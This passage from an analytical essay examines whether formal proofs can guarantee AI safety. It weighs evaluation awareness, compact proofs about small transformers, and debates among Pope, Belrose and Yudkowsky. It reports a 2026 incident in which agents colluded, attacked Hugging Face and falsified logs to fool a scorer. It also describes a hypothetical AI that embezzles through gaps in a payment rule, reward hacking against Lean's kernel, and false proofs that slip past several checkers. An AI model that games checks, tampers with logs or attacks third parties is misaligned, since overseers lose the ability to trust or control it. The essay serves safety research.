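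### Reading the weights

Auditors with access to a model's internals can partly counter evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that, in six open models, a simple classifier trained on internal signals can tell test prompts from real ones fairly well. Researchers can also weaken such signals. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that weakening them modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, but had little effect on other evaluations. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. The method mostly reduced what the model said about being tested, and unspoken awareness was harder to remove.

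A proof about the weights would be better than either technique, because it would cover every input in its scope, including inputs that no auditor tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents such proofs for very small transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. Each transformer was trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by trying them all. The average accuracy of the 151 models was 99.92%.

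To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models pick the largest number. One part of the network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and another part copies whatever gets the most attention. A proof that uses this description can avoid checking most of the inputs individually. If the description doesn't explain part of the network, the proof assumes that part does whatever would hurt accuracy most, much as a security proof assumes the worst of an adversary.

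| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into separate parts | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how those parts work | 2^21 | 70.2% |

Dividing the network into parts cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The guarantee is still much too weak for safety. An accuracy of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, and a hostile model might need only one. Some other short proofs guaranteed practically nothing.

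The worst-case assumption overstates the error by more in larger networks. Suppose 100 parts each contain an unexplained error of +1 or −1. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 10 in either direction. A proof that doesn't establish how they combine has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors and consider it a key obstacle.

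By 2026 even some advocates of formal verification had given up on proving things about a model's weights. They argued that a method whose computation grows almost cubically on a toy problem would need far too much of it for a real model, and that effort was better spent verifying the ordinary software around the model. That seems right for now, though it is a judgement about the computation required, and nobody has proved that shorter proofs are impossible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method more modestly, as a way to grade theories of how a network works, since a more faithful explanation should give a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

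The earlier result about hidden backdoors also limits what auditors can expect to learn from reading the weights, although a model from ordinary training may be much easier to read than the worst case.

### The white-box argument

Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best-known case for optimism in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They argued that even superhuman AI systems will be far more controllable than people, and that each controllable generation can help control the next. In his earlier *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope questioned whether intuitions from computer security are a good guide to alignment research.

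Central to Pope and Belrose's case is the claim that AI systems are "white boxes". *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a hostile reply, objects that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them. It also predicts that an AI will find ways to tell real opportunities from simulated ones. Later measurements of evaluation awareness have made that prediction more plausible. Pope answered that the critic had missed the point. By "white box", he and Belrose meant that developers can optimise the weights directly, which works even if they don't know how the system works inside.

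AI developers can train the possible attacker to make it less likely to attack, an advantage no cryptographer has had. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's score, then adjusts all the weights at once. For a model with a billion weights, getting the same information by changing one weight at a time would take about a billion runs.

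But Pope's answer places the advantage in training rather than in the audit. Gradient descent improves whatever the score measures, and Sam Marks worries, in the discussion under Byrnes's article, that training models to look good to human evaluators will teach them to deceive those evaluators. If developers include an audit's measurements in the score, the model can adapt to the audit after all. Developers can use white-box access to train a model or to check it, but a measurement becomes less useful as a check once they have used it in training.

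Marks agrees that white-box access and control over training are real advantages, and he is very optimistic about systems that are not much smarter than the smartest people. He worries about systems far smarter than that, which developers align in a laboratory and then release into a world where much of what the systems do is hard to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt adds that using each generation to control the next works only if the generations are aligned, not merely unable to cause a catastrophe. His counterexample is a world where every system smarter than people is secretly misaligned and waits for tasks that people can hardly oversee. Each generation could pass its checks until then, so developers would get no warning from the record of successful checks.

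The order of moves also changes when developers release the model. The auditors chose their questions after the weights were fixed, but users choose theirs later still and can spend as long as they like looking for one the auditors missed. Pope and Belrose describe jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its developers' restrictions, as just another way for people to control AI. Marks replies that a developer who wanted the model never to say certain things has failed if a little pressure from a user can make it say them.

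## Whether the system would attack at all

Cryptographers assume that somebody is always searching for a gap, so in the earlier equation they set P(S given G) to 1. This is reasonable because a widely used encryption scheme has many potential attackers, and a single thief or intelligence agency is enough to make the assumption true. A proof about an AI system's own behaviour concerns one potential attacker, or many copies of it, and the system's developers have some influence over what it pursues. The system may never search for a gap, in which case a forecast that uses cryptography's assumption will overestimate the risk, however capable the system is.

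### Three ways of reaching a gap

A system can reach a gap in its safety proof by accident, by optimisation or by strategy, and only strategy requires hostility. In an accident, ordinary work takes the system into a situation the proof failed to cover. In optimisation, using the gap happens to improve a score that the system, or its training procedure, is optimising. In strategy, the system understands that people rely on the guarantee and plans accordingly, choosing what to conceal and when to act.

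Suppose three companies each use an AI system to pay their bills, and each has the same proof that no payment above £10,000 is made without a manager's approval. The proof's reasoning is correct, but its definition applies to each payment separately. A system could pay a £30,000 bill in three payments of £10,000 without asking anyone. Each company receives 10,000 bills a year, 500 of them for more than £10,000.

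The literal system pays invoices as they arrive. About one bill in 1,000 is a large one that the supplier has already split into small invoices, so the system pays ten large bills a year without approval.

The fast system's developers rewarded it for paying suppliers quickly. Approval takes two days, and in training the system scored better whenever it split a large bill. It now splits 400 of the 500 bills.

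The hostile system has a goal of its own that requires money. For two years it sends every large bill to the manager. Then, one day when the manager is away, it makes forty payments of £9,999 to an account it controls.

Counting faulty proofs would not distinguish these three systems, since they all have the same gap, but testing would. By the earlier arithmetic, an auditor who checks 3,000 randomly chosen bills has a 95% chance of catching the literal system, and 100 bills are enough for a 98% chance of catching the fast one. The hostile system passes every test and two years of real work. It misuses the gap on only one day, while the fast system does so more than once a day, though all the suppliers of the fast system's company still receive exactly what they are owed.

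Accidents hardly matter in cryptography. A network fault that scrambled an OCB2 message at random would have about one chance in 2^128 of producing a valid full-length tag. People found almost all the published attacks by looking for them, so we can learn very little from these attacks about how often an AI system would come across a gap in a definition of acceptable conduct by accident. Such a gap could involve actions the system takes every day.

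An optimisation process does not need intelligence to exploit another system's mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) examines plans in which helper systems train or check a main AI system, and it rates the main system's ability to exploit its helper separately from its incentive to do so. One common plan trains a network to predict human approval, then trains the main system to score highly on that network's predictions. For this plan, the paper rates the ability as medium but the incentive and overall risk as high. According to the paper, the adversary in such a plan might be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as gradient descent. Gradient descent does not plan to deceive the helper, but it pushes the main system towards any of the helper's mistakes that raise the score.

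### Designing a system that does not search

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wants AI designers to adopt much of the mindset of computer security, presuming that every proposal is flawed, including their own, and continuing to try to break it. One of his examples is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal and so train the agent to behave. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that the agent could collect more reward by seizing the signal for itself. In Yudkowsky's view, this behaviour would follow directly from the design, so it would not be a malfunction.

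Yudkowsky responds to such an agent with a non-adversarial principle rather than a call for better defences. Under this principle, an AI system and its operators should never come into conflict. If a system has an off-switch, designers should ask how to make the system want the switch to exist before they ask how to guard the switch. He compares physical barriers to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though no sensible plan for the reactor includes a meltdown.

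The argument for the principle is that designers who rely on the system searching for a way out and finding none must think of every kind of exit, including kinds that people rarely consider. An exit they overlook does less harm if the system never searches. Yudkowsky therefore proposes asking whether a system would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, he considers the design wrong, even if the real system is too weak to act. In the equation's notation, he wants P(S given G) close to zero by design and treats a low P(G) as the fallback.

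Yudkowsky calls implementing this principle a major open problem. An agent told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off. If it searches widely enough for ways to get the coffee, as its designers want, that search will include ways to stay switched on, even though nobody gave it a hostile aim. The fast bill-payer posed the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

Paul Christiano argues in *Control and security* that security problems and problems of controlling AI are basically the same set. He expects any trouble caused by a difference between an AI system's values and human values to appear first in a situation that some adversary has constructed. If so, defenders could learn from attacks by people before they had to deal with attacks by AI.

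In the discussion under that post, Wei Dai hoped that the two problems were less alike. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system: proving it secure, or finding its weaknesses before the attacker does. The second fails if the attacker is even slightly cleverer than the defenders, and he did not see how a proof could exploit a realistic limit on the attacker's cleverness. Christiano replied that he hoped to make bad inputs steadily harder to find, and he thought this difficulty was a better measure than the number of bad inputs. His approach amounts to making the search harder when P(G) cannot reach zero.

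Another participant objected that an AI system may be in a position that no outsider is in. It might fail only when its input contains a password that outsiders could not guess, and it might have some influence over when it fails. Research on planted triggers supports this objection. It shows that a model can misbehave on inputs that no efficient test will find, so years of resistance to human attackers would not rule out this kind of failure.

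### An adversary that training need not create

Quintin Pope thinks that security is the wrong model for the part of alignment research that trains systems to have good values, because normally no intelligent opponent is looking for flaws in the training method. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt and those who get through can tell the others how they did it. But a training method that gives a system acceptable values 99% of the time keeps that success rate, because one system turning out badly doesn't make others trained separately any worse.

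Pope adds that machine learning tolerates changes that would break a cryptographic protocol. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a large network barely reduces its performance, whereas swapping two steps of a protocol usually produces nonsense and may create a security flaw. He also thinks a system can have good values without being able to resist every possible input. Enough pain or exhaustion could make any person behave badly, but people with decent values try to avoid such conditions. He thinks it is far easier to train a system to avoid inputs that would corrupt it than to train one that no input could corrupt, and he points out that ChatGPT does not try to jailbreak itself.

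One critic answered that training, though neutral, is still a search for whatever scores well on the chosen data. He thought that most choices of score and data lead to a misaligned system, and that developers therefore need the habits of security work when making them. Another reader noted that an agent with a lasting goal has a reason to get around its own restrictions whenever they forbid an effective way to reach it.

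Pope concedes that a bad enough failure would create a hostile intelligence, and that security thinking would then be appropriate. He denies only that such a future system makes today's research adversarial. He is right about training, but a proof about a trained system concerns the system that training produced. Developers who want such a proof are presumably worried about the one system in 100 that turned out badly, and Pope accepts security thinking for that system.

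His comparison also depends on the failures being rare and unrelated. If the score rewards the use of a gap, gradient descent will push every system it trains towards that gap, even though it does not adapt in order to defeat a method. The developer would then get 100 fast bill-payers whose failures are common and related.

The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a different reason to expect fewer attackers. It takes seriously the argument that slightly wrong values become disastrous when a powerful system pursues them to the limit. But it replies that developers need not build systems whose long-term goals people would be happy to see optimised extremely hard, and it finds the danger less worrying in systems of intermediate capability. If developers can avoid long-term goals of that kind, a system has less reason to attack strategically. Optimisation could still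 lead to an attack, because the fast bill-payer needs no goal beyond paying the current bill.

### When the flaw supplies the attacker

Most attackers of a cryptographic scheme have the same motive whether or not its proof is right. Thieves would want to break into a bank with perfect encryption as much as one using OCB2, whose security proof was wrong. But when a proof claims that an AI system is not hostile, the system can be an attacker only if that claim is false. A flaw in the proof and a motive to exploit it can therefore occur together, so multiplying an average rate of flaws by an average rate of hostility gives the wrong probability of an attack.

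An example with invented numbers shows the size of the error. Suppose developers train 10,000 systems, 1,000 of them hostile, and researchers try to prove that each one will never turn against its operators. They publish proofs for 4,500 of the harmless systems, and 900 of those proofs have a gap that the system has no inclination to use. They also publish proofs for 50 hostile systems. Those 50 proofs must all have a gap, because their conclusion is false.

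| | Harmless systems | Hostile systems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| With a published proof | 4,500 | 50 |
| With a published proof that has a gap | 900 | 50 |

Of the 4,550 published proofs, 950 have a gap, or 21%. Only 1.1% of the systems with a proof are hostile. Multiplying these averages suggests that a gap and a hostile system coincide in about ten cases, but they coincide in 50, since every hostile system is among those with a faulty proof. If hostility is what leads a system to search, then

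P(S given G) = P(S) / P(G)

which is 5.3% here, almost five times the average rate of hostility. The understatement grows as proofs improve. If only 1% of proofs had a gap, multiplying averages would give a figure 100 times too small, although the true risk could never exceed 1%.

Cryptography's own assumption, that every gap has a searcher, would produce a much larger error in the other direction, an overestimate. Suppose a system that searches for a gap manages to use it 60% of the time. The 50 hostile systems would then cause 30 failures, but someone making that assumption would expect 570, 19 times the actual number.

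The most important number in the table is therefore the 50 hostile systems that received a proof. The history of cryptographic errors may help to estimate the total of 950 faulty proofs, but it cannot separate the 50 from the other 900, because no cryptographic scheme turns hostile when its proof is wrong. The 50 would also rise if hostile systems helped with the proofs. If it rose to 500 and the rest of the table stayed the same, 36% of the systems with a faulty proof would be hostile. There would be 300 failures, and an estimate that assumes a constant searcher would be too high by a factor of less than three.

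The dependence disappears when the theorem is about something other than the system's goals. A proof that nobody can forge the signatures on a system's activity log is right or wrong regardless of the system's goals. If such a proof has a 21% chance of a gap and the system has a 10% chance of being hostile, we can multiply these probabilities by the same 60% success rate to get a risk of about 1.3%. A common cause can still link a gap to hostility, since a developer in a hurry may be careless about both training and proofs. The correction also has no effect when a gap is certain, as in Vassilev's theorem about guardrails, because it divides by the probability of a gap, which is then 1.

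Optimisation can also make S depend on G if developers use the same written rule to train the system and to state the theorem. Suppose the fast bill-payer loses marks whenever it breaks the £10,000 rule. A complete rule would penalise dividing a bill, but the faulty one doesn't, so the system gains marks for speed by dividing bills, and training teaches it to do so. P(S given G) can then be close to 1 even if the system isn't hostile. If a second team wrote the theorem's rule independently and included divided bills, the proof would fail and the developers would learn that their system divides them.

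The same question arises when developers combine several safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes how researchers have turned to defence in depth because they accept that no single technique guarantees safety, and it examines whether the techniques fail independently. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together in one case in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail from the same cause. A failure of alignment could be such a cause. Monitoring and containment may look reliable for years only because the system never tries to get past them, and then face a determined attacker once alignment fails.

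### What drove the agents in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI systems searching for a gap unprompted, and the first explanation was at least partly wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test of hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

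*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some of their tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another and began to cooperate through an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents took part, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

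Within hours the agents had a general method for finding the correct answer to any task, so they had little need to steal solutions. Their reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answer and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

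The evidence fits optimisation best. The tasks were impossible by accident, but the agents then worked for days to obtain a passing score. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* similarly classes the behaviour as "score-seeking" and reports no sign of scheming, in which a system hides its misalignment throughout development to serve a long-run aim. It still describes score-seeking as a serious indirect risk in the near term, and a more direct one if models become more capable.

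Some of the behaviour was close to strategic. At least 20% of the agents in the records showed a clear interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people, but falsified logs can mislead people just as well. The agents also made little effort to hide their reasoning, though a system trying to deceive its developers would have had good reason to hide it.

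Wanting a high score does not explain everything either. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own tasks. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances of a valid score, and others pressed them to volunteer. The investigators also found that agents were generally inclined to help "peers". Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

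Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She feels that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks the agents could easily have been much stealthier if they had happened to focus on human investigators. She also expects that within about six months the most advanced agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her argument about ability is strong, but it does not establish whether agents would choose a human target. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

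The figures do not give a single value for P(S given G), because the rate depended heavily on circumstances, particularly on an impossible task and the presence of other agents. The 1,200 agents were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began joined in. Those 533 agents were copies of a few models reading the same messages, so their decisions are much weaker evidence than 533 independent ones would be.

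Readers can rely on the details only up to a point. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI models that often made mistakes, and they could not question the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

Even a perfect proof would not have prevented all of this harm, because the agents damaged an outside company while searching for a way round a check that did not exist. The equation for P(failure) counts only broken guarantees, so it omits harm that a system does while searching for a gap, even when the proof has none. This is a practical reason to prefer Yudkowsky's aim of a system that does not look for gaps.

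According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their restrictions to cheat on tasks. These cases make it hard to argue that AI systems search for gaps only when told to. They are much weaker evidence about whether systems act strategically, because a system waiting for a better moment would not have caused an incident yet. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst ones. The early account of the Hugging Face attack shows why motives need investigating, because the same break-in was consistent with both stealing the answers and trying to understand the scorer.

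An agent that will attack a third party to learn how a scorer works has just as much reason to study any other automatic check that decides whether it succeeds, including a proof checker.

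## AI-written proofs and errors in proof checkers

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, an AI system could write its own safety proof, and people would then have to rely on the program that checks the proof.

People use AI to write these proofs because it makes them far cheaper. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean in 2013, recalls that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it. Companies did it only in critical areas such as cryptography. A talk that Lean published in June 2026 describes an AI system that rewrote zlib, a common compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and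 according to de Moura, AI did the work in 11 days.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are programs in which people or AI systems write proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check. Most of a proof assistant helps the author by expanding shorthand and searching for missing steps. This part can make mistakes without doing harm, because a small part called the kernel checks every step of the finished proof against the rules of logic.

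Lean and Rocq check a proof by checking that an expression has the right type. Programmers use types to prevent errors such as multiplying a name by a date. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. To prove that "P and Q" implies P, the author writes a function that takes such a pair and returns its first part. The kernel confirms that the input is such a pair and that its first part is a proof of P. A false statement should have no objects of its type, so a correct kernel will reject any supposed proof of one.

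People consider it safe to accept a checked proof from an untrusted source because the kernel gives the same result whether the author was careful, lucky or trying to deceive. The same is true of the verifier that checked greatest common divisors.

The guarantee holds only if the trusted base is correct. This base is the software, hardware and definitions that a checked proof relies on, including the kernel. A soundness bug in the kernel lets it accept a proof of a false statement. That makes every statement provable, because a single contradiction implies all others. For example, someone who could prove that 0 = 1 could multiply both sides by 7 to prove that 0 = 7, and could do the same with any other number.

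Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and questions how much work Lean gives its kernel. These bugs used to be a minor worry because a mathematician who wants a correct proof is unlikely to write the strange expression that triggers one, but an author who wants a false proof to pass will look for that expression.

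### Searching the kernels with AI

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug in the kernel. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a release note from Lean (2026). The bug was of little use to an attacker because it required the attacker's own code to run in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had easier ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

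A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is reading it. Mathematicians use them to define new notation and automate dull steps, but a malicious file can use them to change what the word "theorem" does. Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. The user supplies the statement to be proved. Comparator runs the untrusted file in isolation, exports the finished proof as plain data that cannot run, and has the kernel check that the proof matches the user's statement. Comparator would have rejected a false proof that relied on Hulin's bug, but not one that relied on a bug the developers fixed six days later.

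Lean (2026) published release notes on 10 August that list five soundness bugs, including those two, and a possible sixth. Two of the five also affected people who used comparator without an outside checker.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeated steps give 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved it.

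On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a researcher who works on verified proof checkers, published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It had no missing steps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day. De Moura's account, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, attributes the error to the kernel's code, not to the logic Lean is based on.

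Lean lets authors define a type in terms of itself, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. Some types also have a parameter that their contents never use. The kernel dropped these unused parameters when it built the auxiliary type, so it never checked them. An author could put an expression there that broke the typing rules and derive a contradiction from it. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code would have caught the bad expression, but a program inside the file could bypass that part by sending the definition straight to the kernel.

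The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the unused parameters, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression took one part out of a structure, like the first part of the pair described earlier, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. The disproof passed both checkers because the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected was one that nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix was about a week old when Gopinathan reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

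Kumar planned the false proof himself. He had found the kernel bug and used it to draw attention to his new company, which relies on Candle, a proof checker that has itself been proved correct. People who reviewed the disproof could see that it was a cheat, and so could Claude. No public account suggests that a model tried to pass off a false proof as a real one, so the case is not evidence of AI misconduct. It shows that one person with AI help could build a single file that exploited two separate bugs.

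It is less clear why the two bugs came to light in the same month. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests the reason is that models strong enough to find both bugs had become available.

The one-hour repair time counts only from the bug report, whereas the lags of several years in Koblitz and Menezes's table count from the publication of the proof. The Collatz bug had probably existed for some time, since it was also in lean4lean, another checker whose developers had copied that part of their program from the official kernel.

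### How much a second checker adds

The usual response to worries about kernel bugs is to check a proof with several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. If each checker accepts 1% of false proofs and their errors are independent, two checkers will both accept one false proof in 10,000, and three will all accept one in a million.

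Those odds are for a false proof that arises by chance. Lean's checkers are free to download, so an attacker can generate many false proofs, test them in private, and submit only one that passes every checker.

| Checkers | Share of false proofs that pass all of them | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

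Each extra checker makes this search 100 times as long. That would stop a person working by hand, but it might not stop an automated process that can run 30,000 attempts overnight.

An attacker who reads the checkers' source code can improve on trial and error by finding a bug in each checker and then looking for an expression that triggers all of them. This is not always possible, because one kernel may correctly check an expression that exploits the other's bug. Kumar's disproof worked because Lean's kernel ignored one place altogether, so the author could fill it with whatever nanoda would accept. Lean's release note of 28 July (Lean, 2026) confirms that the nature of the bug made such a combination possible. A bug of this kind makes a second checker much less useful, since the attacker only has to fool the second checker.

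Real checkers are not fully independent either. The copied code in lean4lean is one example. Suppose half of each checker's 1% error rate comes from a mistake they share, such as misunderstanding the same rule. Two checkers will then both accept a false proof about 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often as multiplying their error rates would suggest. Adding more checkers with the same mistake would hardly lower that figure.

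In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers on valid and invalid proofs, listed more than a dozen checkers, some of them closely related. Kefir and pestka each appeared twice, compiled in different ways. Three others, con-leche, con-ron and con-agua, fell short of a perfect score by the same number of tests in each category, which suggests that they share a design.

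AI also writes some of the checkers. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, an agent running on Claude Code did all the work on that program. In 277 tests, the checker gave three wrong verdicts and declined to give a verdict in 44. An AI-written checker can still catch errors that human programmers miss. But if the same model writes both a proof and the program that checks it, any misunderstanding of Lean's rules is likely to appear in both. A hostile model could also plant a bug in the checker, as saboteurs do in encryption software.

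Extra checkers are still useful. According to Lean's June talk, disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. This is true of honest errors and careless attacks, but a careful attacker will submit a proof only if every kernel accepts it.

### Defences since July

After the Collatz episode, Lean's developers promised more testing and more independent kernels, and advised people who handle possibly malicious proofs to keep both Lean and nanoda up to date. The August release made the kernel stricter in several places where nobody had found an exploit. One change makes the kernel compare the names of structures' types, which is similar to the check that nanoda had lacked.

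A stronger defence is a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a wrong proof. Two such checkers, con-leche and con-ron, helped test the largest AI-written proof so far. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library declared it correct the next day. They had run several checkers on an export of the proof that contained no executable code.

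Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof said to have passed Lean: is the statement the right one, does the file compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies them to the Riemann proof. The statement uses a one-line definition that was already in the library and was not written by Alpöge. Every kernel accepted the proof, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks at MIT, puts the chance that something is wrong at about zero.

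Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* argues that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. The Collatz case shows that this can happen with two checkers, but this proof went through more checkers, two of which have themselves been proved correct, and there is no sign that anyone wanted to get a false proof past them. Sutherland's estimate seems reasonable.

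People who use a verified proof checker must still trust some things. For checkers built with CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a correctness proof, CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists the definitions of the input format and the logic, the mathematical model of the processor, and HOL4, the proof assistant in which the developers verified the checker. A bug in HOL4's kernel, the code that checks its proofs, could let through a false proof that the checker is correct. The advantage is that an attacker would have to find that bug and then use it against people who chose the checker and its proof themselves.

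Users can also lose the kernel's protection by choosing a faster method. Lean lets them settle a calculation by running compiled code and trusting the answer, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. In September 2026, while testing GPT-5.6 on code review, the security company Trail of Bits found that the compiled version of a text-handling function gave different answers from its logical definition. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows how the company used this contradiction to produce a tiny false proof of the theorem. Anthropic's genuine proof takes 13 million lines. The kernel was not at fault. The false proof was easy to spot because Lean lists trust in compiled code as an extra axiom. Lean's developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the report and repaired the rest within five days.

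Formal proofs are also easier to recheck than the proofs in the cryptographic record. When cryptographers found the flaw in Dilithium's analysis, people had to reread other papers to see whether they relied on the same faulty step. After a kernel repair, anyone can run old proofs through the new version. Nanoda checked all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in 28 minutes on a large machine. But rechecking comes too late if people have already acted on a false safety proof.

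### A wager on the next false proof

In December 2025, Rute (2025) told other Lean users that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far. In September 2026, two specialists in formal verification made a bet about how long experts would take to notice such an exploit. One, a researcher with a background in computer security, bet $256 that within a year someone would post an AI-written Lean proof of a significant result that passed comparator but was wrong. At least two experienced Lean programmers would have to spend time on the proof, and it would have to take 48 hours or longer for anyone to discover the flaw, which could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. The other, who writes and reviews Lean's internal programs at the Mathlib Initiative, bet against this. The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice.

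They agree on a great deal. Both expect people to find more soundness bugs in Lean, and both expect capable models to cheat.

The security researcher is mainly concerned about training. AI companies have good reason to reward models for writing Lean proofs, because a computer can check them. But models trained by reward have often learned to exploit flaws in how the reward is given. Suppose a model makes ten million attempts at proofs in training, and one in a million passes because of a kernel bug. Those ten false proofs earn the same reward as real ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. This can happen without any hostility in the model, as it did when the bill-paying system split its payments. Repairing the kernel later would not remove what the model had learned, and a model that had learned to fool both a kernel and the systems monitoring it might be able to fool people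 too.

OpenAI has reported several soundness bugs to Lean's developers. It is unclear whether its staff were looking for all of them or whether models found some while pursuing a reward.

The Lean programmer accepts most of this but thinks a false proof would be hard to hide from people looking for it. The exported proof is plain data, so investigators can study it safely for as long as they like. They can print its definitions, trace how Lean processes them, or write new tests on the spot. When someone rewrites the bad definition in the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. To stay hidden, a trick that fools the kernel would have to look normal under every such test. Code that interferes with Lean's normal operation also has to call certain unusual functions, which reviewers can search for.

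His argument is strongest for short proofs. He worries about a small exploit hidden in a huge proof, since a language model can easily produce 100 million lines, and he admits that he has said little about wrong statements. Automatic tests can handle proofs of that length, but an attacker can run the checkers and any published tests before posting the proof. The community's advantage then depends on tests that its members devise after the proof is posted, much as an auditor benefits from choosing questions after a model's weights are fixed.

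No published case had met the terms by early December 2026. The Trail of Bits demonstration openly depended on an extra axiom. The Riemann proof is AI-written and important and has drawn intense expert attention, but nobody has found a flaw in it.

The bet also covers a setting in which flaws are unusually easy to detect. A sensational theorem on a public forum attracts dozens of experts, while a company might check a safety proof about its own system privately and deploy the system the same day. In training, the model gets its reward as soon as the checker accepts the proof, usually without anyone reading it. The terms also require someone to discover the flaw, so the Lean programmer would win if an AI system posted a false proof that nobody had exposed by September 2027.

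## What the theorem leaves outside: definitions and the physical system

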